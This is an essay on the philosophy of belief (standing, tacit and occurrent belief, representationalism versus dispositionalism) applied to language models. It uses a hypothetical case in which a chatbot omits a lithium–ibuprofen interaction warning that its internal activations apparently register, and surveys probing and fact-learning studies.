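# Dispositional, Tacit and Occurrent Belief and the Information Inside Language Models

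## An unspoken risk inside a model, and the terms for describing it

Philosophers say that a person believes something when they take it to be true. This covers far more than faith or considered opinion. People believe that they have heads and that the mug is on the desk, even while thinking about something else. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this state consists in, and the dispute now also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can inspect the numbers inside a model while it produces an answer, and they sometimes find information there about a danger that the answer does not mention. Whether the model believes there is a danger depends partly on facts about the model and partly on what belief is.

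### The lithium case

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they take lithium for bipolar disorder. A few messages later, they mention a sprained ankle and ask how often they can take ibuprofen. The model replies with the number of tablets, the hours to leave between doses, and advice to take them with food. Neither the reply nor the reasoning the model wrote before it contains a warning about lithium. But a researcher who examines the model's internal activity during the exchange finds a pattern that, across many other conversations, occurs with dangerous drug combinations and not with harmless ones. This report calls this example the lithium case.

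The drug interaction in this made-up conversation is real. Lithium leaves the body through the kidneys, and ibuprofen, like other non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), reduces blood flow to them, so more lithium stays in the blood. This mechanism appears on the US label that RemedyRepack (2026), a drug repackager, supplies with its lithium, and on an older label from the FDA, the US drug regulator, which names ibuprofen as an example. The margin for error is small, since the FDA label gives a therapeutic range of 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre and toxic concentrations start at 1.5. Poisoning can begin with a fine tremor and end in seizures, coma or death. *Cautions with other medicines*, patient advice from the NHS, the British health service, also lists ibuprofen among the medicines to check with a doctor or pharmacist.

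Malhi, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Lithium therapy and its interactions*, tell prescribers to advise patients on lithium to avoid NSAIDs, but they add that regular use is a bigger problem than occasional use, and they allow for the drugs under medical guidance with closer monitoring. The user asked for a schedule, so the worry is more about repeated doses than a single tablet. "This is dangerous" is short for the more careful claim that regular ibuprofen, without extra blood tests, could push this user's lithium to a toxic level.

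The silent model is plausible. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Some of the cases involved drug interactions or unsuitable over-the-counter medicines. The model missed more than half of the 144 hazardous cases, although a simple classifier applied to its internal states could separate hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly.

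### Standing belief, occurrent belief, and an overworked word

Most philosophers treat belief as a *propositional attitude*, a stance someone takes toward a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. One person may believe it, another may doubt it, and a third may suppose it for the sake of argument.

Both halves of the term matter for the lithium case. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding active concepts inside a system is not enough to tell what it represents, since activity for *kill* and *humans* fits both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Similarly, activity for *lithium*, *ibuprofen* and *danger* would fit the thought that the combination is dangerous, the thought that it isn't, and the question of whether it is. Even a clear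 representation of the right proposition could be part of a supposition rather than a belief.

Beliefs also differ in whether the person is currently thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought. When it does come to mind, perhaps because a colleague walks in wearing one, Harry has the belief *occurrently*. The rest of the time he has it only *dispositionally*, and philosophers also call this a *standing* belief. The contrast is an ordinary one that isn't specific to minds. "Salt dissolves in water" is true of dry salt in a jar, and "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, as long as there are conditions under which she would actually run one.

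According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some standing beliefs are more accessible than others, and different prompts trigger recall differently. That remark is about people, but it is relevant to the lithium case, where a question about an ankle may be a poor prompt for a fact about kidneys.

"Dispositional" has at least three uses in this literature. One is for a kind of belief, such as Harry's belief about ties while he is thinking about lunch. Another is for a theory, *dispositionalism*, on which all believing is a matter of dispositions. Someone who thinks that beliefs are sentences stored in the head can accept the kind without the theory, and say that Harry's sentence about ties is in storage most of the day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry observes that a strict version of the theory may even rule out occurrent belief, because a passing thought about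 ugly ties would be a symptom of the belief rather than the belief itself. Chalmers prefers to call the active state a "judgment" for a related reason.

Some writers also use "dispositional" for *tacit* beliefs, which a believer doesn't store but which follow quickly from what it does store. Chalmers comes close to this when he writes that a system that believes *p* arguably "dispositionally believes" *p-or-q* for every *q*. That would give any believer infinitely many beliefs, most of which it will never entertain, whereas Harry has at least thought about ties. We can avoid the confusion by keeping "standing" for Harry's case, "tacit" for the unstored consequences, and "dispositionalism" for the theory.

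### From text to activations to an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "ibuprofen" can reflect that "lithium" appeared earlier in the conversation. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce a full answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole process hundreds of times.

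A language model computes with two kinds of numbers. The *weights* are the values set by training, often billions of them, and they determine how each layer transforms its input. They are the same for every user, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. The *activations* are the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. Training first adjusts the weights to predict the next token of a vast amount of text, and later to favour answers that people rate as helpful, honest and harmless. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding from this history that a model only predicts tokens. A training objective explains how a system came to be as it is, but it does not settle what the system learned to do along the way.

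*Probing* is a way of reading activations. To build a probe for the lithium case, a researcher would collect several hundred conversations that doctors have labeled dangerous or harmless, run the model on each, and record the activations at some layer. The researcher would then fit a simple classifier to predict the doctors' labels from those activations. The usual probe is linear. It computes **w**·**a** + *b*, a weighted sum of the activations **a** plus a constant, and classifies the conversation as dangerous when the total is above zero. Fitting the probe means finding good values for **w** and *b*. The researcher would then test whether the probe also classifies conversations not used in the fitting correctly.

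A successful probe shows that a classifier can find the information in the model, but not that the model uses it. Chalmers reports the standard objection that correlations are easy to find. In the lithium case, the probe might have detected only that two drug names appeared in the same conversation, which would coincide with danger often enough for the probe to score well.

*Steering* means changing the activations partway through and observing the effect on the output. The best-known demonstration of probing and steering together uses the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves and found that probes could recover from its activations which squares held which colour. They then altered the activations so that a black tile would read as white, and the network's next moves suited the altered board. Millière and Buckner conclude more generally that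 an internal state represents a feature of the world only if it carries information about that feature and the system uses that information in its further processing. They add that a representation must also be able to be wrong, which neither probing nor steering establishes by itself.

Suppose a researcher strengthens the danger pattern in the lithium case and a warning appears. This is evidence that the pattern can affect warnings, but weaker evidence about what it did in the original conversation, where nobody strengthened it. Removing the pattern would test that more directly. If the model still wrote the same ibuprofen schedule word for word, the pattern probably had no effect on the original.

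### Three places to look for the danger

One might look for the danger in the weights, in the activations for this conversation, or in the written text, including both the answer and any reasoning written before it. By stipulation, the text in the lithium case does not mention the danger, but the activations carry a readable pattern. The weights presumably hold the general pharmacology, since the pattern would be hard to explain without it.

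Matching these places to the two kinds of belief is reasonable as a first sketch, but it fails in several respects. In Chalmers's rough version, a neural network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional ones. In the lithium case, the model would then have a dispositional belief that NSAIDs raise lithium levels and an occurrent belief that this user is at risk.

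The model's weights cannot hold a belief about this user, because the model had no information about the user before the conversation began. Yet between the message about lithium and the message about the ankle, the information that the user takes lithium is available but unused, much like Harry's opinion of ties during lunch. If anything in the model counts as a standing belief about the user, it depends on the earlier text and the activations computed from it, as well as the weights.

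The information in the weights is also hard to itemise. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues located the layers of GPT-J most responsible for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then edited the model to output "Rome" instead. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, whereas a person who believed the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions.

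The weights in the lithium case could be patchy in a similar way. Perhaps they encode the separate facts that kidneys clear lithium and that ibuprofen reduces blood flow to the kidneys, and the model would combine these only when asked. The model might then have a tacit belief about the risk, or it might not have a belief yet, only what the philosopher Robert Audi calls a disposition to believe.

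Activations are no better a place to locate occurrent belief, because they can contain information that is not in use. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three small open models 60 cases and asked them to judge how urgently each patient needed care. While a model read the case, a probe could pick out the emergencies with a score between 0.95 and 1.00, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the token from which the model picked its multiple-choice letter, the same information was harder to detect, and the medical features the researchers had identified were inactive.

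They leave open whether clinical information they did not measure had an effect there. Still, their result means that a report that "the danger is in the activations" is incomplete unless it also says at which token, at which layer, and with what effect on the reply. An occurrent belief that ibuprofen is risky for this user should have some effect around when the model settles on a schedule.

Written text is an imperfect sign of a judgment, even if it looks like the safest one. Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that the reasoning a model writes out often misstates why it gave its answer, and he adds that such reasoning is probably very incomplete. So the model's silence in the lithium case does not show that it made no judgment about the risk. A warning would also have been weak evidence of a judgment if the model adds "check with your pharmacist" to every answer about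 medicines.

### Four accounts of believing

Whether any of this amounts to belief depends on what believing is, and four families of theory dominate the discussion.

- *Representationalism* holds that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it, or of something that yields it, playing a belief-like role.
- *Dispositionalism* holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and perhaps feel as a believer of it would, whatever the internal machinery.
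- *Interpretationism* holds that a system believes something if crediting it with that belief is part of a good way for an outside observer to make sense of its behaviour.
- *Functionalism* holds that what makes a state a belief is what typically causes it and what it typically causes in turn.

These four views can overlap. A functionalist can also be a representationalist, and one can see dispositionalism as a form of functionalism that counts only a state's effects. But the views emphasize different evidence. A representationalist will find a probe result fairly directly relevant and will want to know what role the pattern plays. An interpretationist will care much more about what the model does when the user rephrases the question.

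A sceptic may object that language models have no beliefs, so the lithium case raises no question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that ascribing belief to artificial systems is controversial and that no theory of belief is universally accepted. Chalmers suggests avoiding part of the dispute by speaking of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which play the same explanatory role as beliefs and goals but don't require consciousness or a mind.

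*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further, concluding that all viable interpretationist theories and all viable narrow dispositionalist theories predict that language agents have beliefs and desires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) adds behavioural evidence. It reports that highly capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, which was not clearly true of early models. It also grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

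Even if we grant, against the sceptic, that language models have beliefs, the lithium case remains open. A model might have many beliefs about drugs without believing that this user, with this ankle, is at risk. The harder question is what must be true of the lithium case for "the model believes this is dangerous" to be true.

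## Belief as stored content, and beliefs that are never stored

A familiar answer is that believing something requires having its content stored. Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it while watching a video about molluscs. Something in Kai's memory must have represented the fact in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces representationalism with this story and reports that most philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the picture. On this view, the model in the lithium case believes there is a danger only if something inside it means "ibuprofen is dangerous for this user", or at least quickly yields that thought.

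### The belief box

Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, thought that the mind stores sentences in an inner code, the "language of thought". He supported this view by pointing to the way thoughts recombine. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, which is easy to explain if both thoughts are built from the same parts.

A stored sentence could also be part of a wish or a supposition, and philosophers mark this difference with the metaphor of a *belief box*, which Stephen Schiffer introduced and Fodor developed. "There is beer in the fridge" is a belief when it is in the belief box and a wish when it is in the desire box. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a theory of this kind but dislike the metaphor, because it suggests that the brain keeps all its beliefs in one place. On their reading,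 the metaphor implies nothing about storage, only that the same representation can serve in different attitudes, depending on how the rest of the mind relates to it.

For a belief, that relation has to make the representation available for relevant inferences and for working out how to get what one wants. The representation doesn't have to be in use, since Kai's belief about snails was a standing one. But if it could never affect Kai's reasoning or choices, it wouldn't be a belief, however accurate it was. In the lithium case, the danger pattern therefore isn't a belief if a researcher's probe can read it but the processes that produce the ibuprofen schedule can't use it.

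None of this explains why an inner state means one thing and not another. Fred Dretske argued that a state gets its meaning from its function. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points downward as well as north, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. For Dretske, an organism represents P when it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only if P holds, and that part is in that state. The magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-poor water is. Dretske did not think this gave the bacteria beliefs. He thought beliefs required many such indicators working together, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the exact number as a matter of terminology.

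Dretske's account requires more of the danger pattern than a good probe score. Training could have given the pattern the function of indicating danger if the model's answers improved because the pattern tracked danger. But if the pattern responds only to a pair of drug names, it carries some information about danger without having that function, so on this account it doesn't represent danger.

### Fewer than nine planets

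You believe that there are eight planets. You also seem to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. You would agree with each of these immediately and be surprised to find any of them false, but no brain could store a separate sentence for every one.

The problem also arises for everyday beliefs, not just those about infinite series of numbers. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, a critique of representationalism, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines Cynthia, who has four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and that there are about four bottles in the usual place. If nine features of such a belief can each take ten values, Cynthia has about a billion beliefs about her beer. Storing even 1 percent of them would require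 ten million representations.

Representationalists responded that the mind stores only a few *core* beliefs and that the rest are tacit. Daniel Dennett discussed a simple test, on which someone tacitly believes whatever they can swiftly derive from something stored. Cynthia might store only "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door" and derive the rest from that and a few facts about fridges and lager. Hartry Field and William Lycan saw that swiftness, unlike storage, is a matter of degree, so the test draws no sharp line between what someone tacitly believes and what they could merely work out.

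Swift derivability also misses some cases. Dennett described a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, but "get the queen out early" is not among them and doesn't follow quickly from any of them. The tendency results from how the software and hardware work together. Few people would say that a chess program literally has beliefs, but a person could have a similar tendency. If the representationalist counts that tendency as a belief, a pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, and representationalism starts to collapse into dispositionalism.

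A chatbot could resemble the chess program. Suppose training left a model with a tendency to advise anyone who mentions a prescription against taking ibuprofen. This tendency would protect the lithium user, and to an observer it would look like knowledge that the two drugs interact, even if the model stored nothing about lithium and kidneys.

Another response to Cynthia's billion beliefs is that the mind stores something like maps instead of sentences. A map of the solar system with eight planets already shows that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than ten. Maps are also easy to update. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast, whereas someone who corrects the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" still has to infer the other consequences. But maps represent vagueness and inconsistency poorly. It is hard to draw "some lakes east of the mountain"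 without deciding how many there are and where, and a person with contradictory beliefs about an area would seem to need two maps of it. The edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't fit either account neatly, because its outputs immediately reflected some consequences of the change but not others that were just as closely related to it.

### Schwitzgebel's objections and a reply

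Schwitzgebel's target is what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. He ascribes four theses to it:

- *Presence*: in the standard case, believing P requires a representation with the content P somewhere in the mind.
- *Discreteness*: apart from brief or rare exceptions, that representation is either there or not there, never 23 percent there.
- *Kinematics*: rational action comes from beliefs and desires causally interacting in virtue of their contents, and rational inference comes from beliefs interacting in the same way.
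- *Specificity*: particular stored beliefs and desires do this work on a given occasion, as opposed to their close neighbours.

Tacit belief is a problem for Presence. If Cynthia stores only a handful of her billion beliefs, the "standard case" is very rare. A representationalist can respond by revising the thesis to say that believing P requires a stored representation from which P can be quickly derived.

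The revision creates a worse problem, because it implies that people have beliefs they don't have. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people didn't believe that about 112 until they did the sum. They had only what Audi calls a disposition to believe it. The problem is even worse if two of a person's stored beliefs contradict each other. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so that person would arguably believe every proposition.

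Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could find the line between core and tacit beliefs. Perhaps Cynthia stores "there's beer in the fridge" and derives the claim about Lucky Lager, or perhaps it's the other way round, or she stores both, or neither. Timing her answers might help a little, but the time she takes to process the words would blur the result. Activity in brain regions involved in inference would be hard to interpret, because those regions might be active for many other reasons. Schwitzgebel adapted this argument from his chapter *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, where he makes the broader charge that representationalists commit themselves to far more about the architecture of the mind than they have evidence for.

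Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had replied to an earlier version of this challenge. They treat what a person stores as an ordinary empirical question. Other things being equal, making an inference takes longer than activating a stored representation, so someone who stores "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They admit that other things are often not equal. Recalling the password for a rarely used website may take longer than confirming that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush, a comparison nobody has stored. So they predict only relative speeds. For human subjects, that concession leaves most of Schwitzgebel's doubt unanswered, because every interesting comparison will involve different words and different histories of use.

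They are more helpful on contradictions. On their view, the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments, so a person can hold conflicting beliefs for years without bringing them together. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Any claim follows logically from inconsistent beliefs like these, but Lewis didn't come to believe every claim. If a derivation has to draw on beliefs that the mind can bring together, conflicting beliefs in different fragments don't make every claim derivable.

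Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish storage from access. Someone who is slowly forgetting a name may recognise it without being able to recall it, so the name is still stored but can be accessed in fewer ways.

### Teaching a model one fact

Researchers don't control what Cynthia has read about beer, but they can choose the sentences a language model trains on, ask about a consequence that none of them states, and examine the activations while the model answers. This makes the line between core and tacit beliefs much easier to investigate, although a correct answer can still be ambiguous, because the model may have derived the consequence when asked or training may have left a separate record of it.

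The best-known experiment of this kind found that a model trained on facts stated in one order could almost never reproduce them in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) *fine-tuned* GPT-3, which means they trained the existing model further on a small set of texts. The texts stated invented facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each fact. When the texts put the description first, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the texts put the name first, it supplied the description from the name 50.0% of the time and the name from the description 0.0% of the time.

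Few claims can be derived as swiftly as "B is A" from "A is B", and we would never say that a person believed one but had yet to form a view about the other. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle make the inference without showing it in its output. They therefore checked the probabilities the model gave to different names when prompted with a description, and found no sign of even a faint tacit belief, since the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

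But the same models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. So what a model can quickly derive depends on whether the starting fact is in its weights or in the conversation. This matters for the lithium case, where the relevant information is split between the two.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, confirms that the reversal curse is a problem of word order and traces it to left-to-right training. It finds that models do understand inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removes the failure.

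*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little evidence that a model trained to recall a fact in both directions has learned it as a single fact. The paper tested training methods that hide words in a sentence and require the model to fill them in, so that it sometimes has to predict the first name in the sentence from the rest. On invented celebrities, this raised reversal accuracy to 86.4% for one type of model and 45.0% for another. When training never hid the first name, accuracy fell to 0%.

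They then compared the activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. A linear probe could not reliably distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from that fact to another one. In one type of model, this was so even when the other fact was wholly unrelated. This suggests that the models store two entries, though the test covers only linear relationships and a more complicated link might exist. Schwitzgebel thought it hard to see how anyone could determine whether Cynthia stores one belief or two. The experiment still gives some evidence on that question, and it favours two core beliefs, neither of them tacit.

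A model can also fail to answer because it has poor access to a fact it has stored. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared two copies of a small model. One was first trained on facts in five different formats, and the other on the same facts only as plain statements. Both were then trained identically on new facts about invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both could complete that sentence almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on five formats gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the other copy 0.0%.

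The second copy had learned the capitals. When the researchers replaced its activations just before the answer with those from the plain sentence, its score on the list entry rose from zero to 96.3%. This is an experimentally produced case of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between storage and access. It also shows that one unanswered question is not enough to conclude that a model lacks a belief.

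### Two facts and the step between them

Most tacit beliefs draw on more than one stored fact. Researchers study the simplest case with *two-hop* questions, which require a model to find one fact and use it to look up another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models what to do. The test used the other 243 pairs.

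The models had learned the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but they were at chance when they had to answer immediately. If "swift" means "without written working", the birthplace of Russ's spouse was not a tacit belief of any of these models, just as the divisibility of 112 is not a tacit belief of someone who has to work it out on paper.

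The result depended on how the facts were presented. The models could sometimes answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. In another version, only the first fact was invented, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala. The second was a fact the model had already learned, such as who created Scala. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered about 20% of these two-hop questions without written reasoning. That rate is modest, but a shortcut could not explain it, because nobody had written about that person's favourite language before.

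Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*) studied the step itself in a small network trained from scratch on artificial facts. The network learned every individual fact, but it could combine two of them only if the second had already served as the second step of some combination in training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance. Its lower layers correctly identified the intermediate entity (the equivalent of Hay), but its upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output and couldn't use the entity to look up anything further.

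Where the network succeeded, the researchers replaced its representation of the intermediate entity with one of the same entity from a different context. As training went on, the swap increasingly left the answer unchanged, while random noise in the same place disrupted it. So the answer depended on the intermediate step. This is about as direct as evidence of derivation gets, and response times in people can't provide evidence of this kind.

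Zhang and colleagues repaired the failures by running the signal through the same layers twice. This fix may not work in ordinary training, where a model learns to predict every word, not only the answers. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard network and two looped networks trained this way could answer almost no two-hop questions whose intermediate entity had not been used in such questions during training. Their own design did better for a while but then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts.

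These results come from small networks or newly taught facts, and they understate how well large models do with familiar knowledge. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required them to answer immediately. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. With four hops, every model was at or near chance.

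Gemini 3 Pro achieved those scores when the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the counting, it scored 46% and 18%. The added numbers contain no hint about the answer, but each extra token lets the model do more computation. Field and Lycan's point that swiftness comes in degrees therefore applies literally to a language model, and we have to choose where to draw the line between what it tacitly believes and what it could work out.

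Even a correct immediate answer doesn't show that the model took the intermediate step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether language models break such questions into steps or encode the combined relation directly. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues that found a two-step route operating alongside a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same answer could then be core by one route and tacit by the other, which makes it hard to sort beliefs into these two categories.

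How a model learns a fact strongly affects how well it can use that fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked, for example, whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They gave each answer a lenient score, which credited stating the fact, and a strict score, which required the right conclusion. When training repeated the same statement of a fact, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, because the models could often recite the fact without applying it. When training used 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

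Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences, which might have made the later questions easy. But a control experiment used only examples that restated or asked for the fact, and the gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. So a model can gain usable consequences along with a fact, without being trained on each consequence separately. The theory of tacit belief requires this, and the reversal experiments failed to find it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, add that facts a model can recall equally well may still differ in how well they support new learning, which depends more on how readily a linear readout can recover the structure the facts share.

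O'Neill and colleagues also tested what was left after the models had learned twenty facts in a row. In 54 cases with repetitive training, a model failed every question about an earlier fact but still gave the original statement a higher probability than before it had learned the fact, keeping a median of 69% of the initial increase. This fits badly with Discreteness. A trace that shrinks by degrees and no longer lets the model answer any question looks a lot like the partial presence that the thesis excludes, even though a defender could say that the representation is fully present and only access to it has faded.

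The line between core and tacit beliefs is thus more testable than Schwitzgebel supposed, at least in models, but the tests draw it in a different place than ordinary talk about belief would. They treat "A is B" and "B is A" as separate beliefs, and they make a belief about a capital city depend on whether a colon is present.

### Explicit, tacit or absent in the lithium case

The general fact that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels is a good candidate for a core belief. Drug labels and patient leaflets state it outright, in many wordings, and a model has probably seen plenty of them. But the reversal experiments suggest that if a model learned the fact mainly from texts about lithium, it might list ibuprofen among the drugs to avoid with lithium, yet omit lithium when someone asks what to avoid with ibuprofen. Our conversation already names both drugs, which should make this less of an obstacle.

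The belief about this particular user can't come from the weights alone. It would be *explicit* if the activations contained a representation that regular ibuprofen could poison this person, and if that representation were ready for use in the model's inferences and in planning its reply. The probe result supports the first condition, provided the pattern means danger and not just "two drugs", but it provides little evidence about the second. The model's silence doesn't settle the second either, since a belief can be ready for use and go unused. A better test would be to make follow-up requests that don't mention safety, such as for a weekly medication plan. If strengthening or removing the pattern changed the plan in sensible ways, that would be fairly strong evidence of an explicit belief.

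The belief would be *tacit* if the model had no such representation but could immediately derive the belief from the user's message about lithium and the stored fact about the two drugs. Like the Scala experiment, this combines a new fact with a familiar one, but it should be easier because the new fact is in the prompt. A researcher could test this by requiring a one-word answer to "Is this safe for me?" and then repeating the conversation with a harmless medicine in place of lithium. If the model needed a page of written reasoning to reach the right answer, it would be hard to say that it derived the belief "swiftly", and so hard to call the belief tacit.

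The belief would be absent if the model stored both pieces of information but could not combine them, like the models that stored the facts about Russ and Hay but could not produce the birthplace of Russ's spouse. It would also be absent if the pattern tracked only the presence of two drug names, or if the model had only a general tendency toward caution. The model does not lack information in any of these cases, so a researcher who found all the relevant pharmacology in the weights would still not have found the belief.

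The one-word test has a flaw that more careful measurement won't remove. "Is this safe for me?" is a much better cue than a question about a sprained ankle, and it might prompt the model to put the two facts together for the first time. A quick, correct "no" would then show that the model was ready to form the belief, but would not settle whether it already had the belief while writing the schedule.

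## Having a belief and being disposed to form one

Robert Audi addressed this flaw in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (*Noûs*, 1994), which also opens his collection *Rational Belief* (2015). He argued that a quick, confident answer often misleads us about what a person believed before we asked. Many of the standing beliefs that a question seems to bring out form only when it is asked. Until then, the person just has a readiness to form them, which Audi called a disposition to believe.

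### Retrieving a belief and forming one

A standing belief and a disposition to believe can both go unused for years and then lead a person to give the same "yes". Audi distinguishes them partly by how the person arrives at the proposition. A person with a standing belief does so "by a retrieval process that draws on memory", according to the review of the collection *Rational Belief* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person with only a disposition to believe has to form the belief. The reviewer can retrieve the belief that their computer has a QWERTY keyboard, but most of us would have to form beliefs about most facts relating one number to another, because we have never considered them.

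Audi describes dispositions in terms of "realization conditions" and "constitutive manifestations". *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition* (Byerly 2012) explains these terms with a fragile glass. The realization conditions are whatever triggers the disposition, here a certain amount of pressure. The manifestation is the result, here shattering. It is constitutive because a disposition that never involved breaking wouldn't be fragility.

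The same question can trigger either a standing belief or a disposition to believe, but the two manifest differently. Harry already believes that plaid ties are hideous, so when a colleague asks whether they are, he expresses that belief by saying yes. If someone asks him about a proposition he has never considered but is disposed to believe, the disposition manifests when he forms the belief, and his "yes" expresses the belief he has just formed.

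A disposition to believe rests on something the person already has, such as other beliefs, a perception or a memory. Audi uses this basis to distinguish it from the mere capacity to come to believe something, which people have for almost any proposition, given enough evidence. Someone with the disposition only has to think of the proposition, though even then the belief may not follow. Byerly mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. Their appearance inclines us to believe that they are unequal, but anyone who knows the illusion will resist.

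### Is 112 divisible by 3?

Schwitzgebel's example of 112 shows why it matters whether someone has a belief or is only disposed to form it. Someone may know the digit rule for multiples of 3 but never have thought about this number. If a friend suggests seating 112 guests at tables of three with no empty chairs, they may well agree. If a printed list of multiples of 3 includes 112, they won't notice the mistake. Once they add the digits, they would object to the seating plan and spot the misprint. The addition takes about two seconds, but it changes what they are prepared to do, and the test of swift derivability misses that change.

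Schwitzgebel, who allows that the distinction has a fuzzy border, credits this person with a disposition to believe before they do the sum. By Audi's own standard, even that may be too generous, because the person has to do the adding as well as think of the proposition before they believe it. Strictly, they may have only a capacity to find out. The difference hardly matters for a three-digit number, where the adding is quick, but it plainly matters for an eight-digit one. The example of 112 falls on Audi's line between a disposition and a capacity, which needs more work according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

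Some philosophers reject the distinction. Declan Smithies, whom *Book Symposium* (2021) quotes, holds that to believe p is "to be disposed to judge that p when you consider the question". How many beliefs this gives a person depends on what "consider" means. If considering a question includes adding up digits, anyone who knows the rule already has a belief about every whole number. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, discusses a similar view and takes "consider" to mean only that the thought occurs to the person. That reading excludes the belief about 112, but it still counts someone as believing every proposition that would convince them as soon as it came to mind.

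### Mary's height

People have many tacit beliefs. William Lycan wrote that his wife Mary believed that she was less than eighteen feet tall and that snow in Stockholm doesn't turn bright orange when it lands. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, objects that if knowing she is under six feet is enough for Mary to believe she is under eighteen, then she has infinitely many beliefs about her height, as with beliefs about the number of planets.

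In a passage that Paterson quotes, Audi grants that prior belief is the "readiest explanation" of why people answer such questions without having to think, but he denies that it is the best one. A disposition to believe explains the instant "yes" just as well, without requiring an infinite stock of beliefs.

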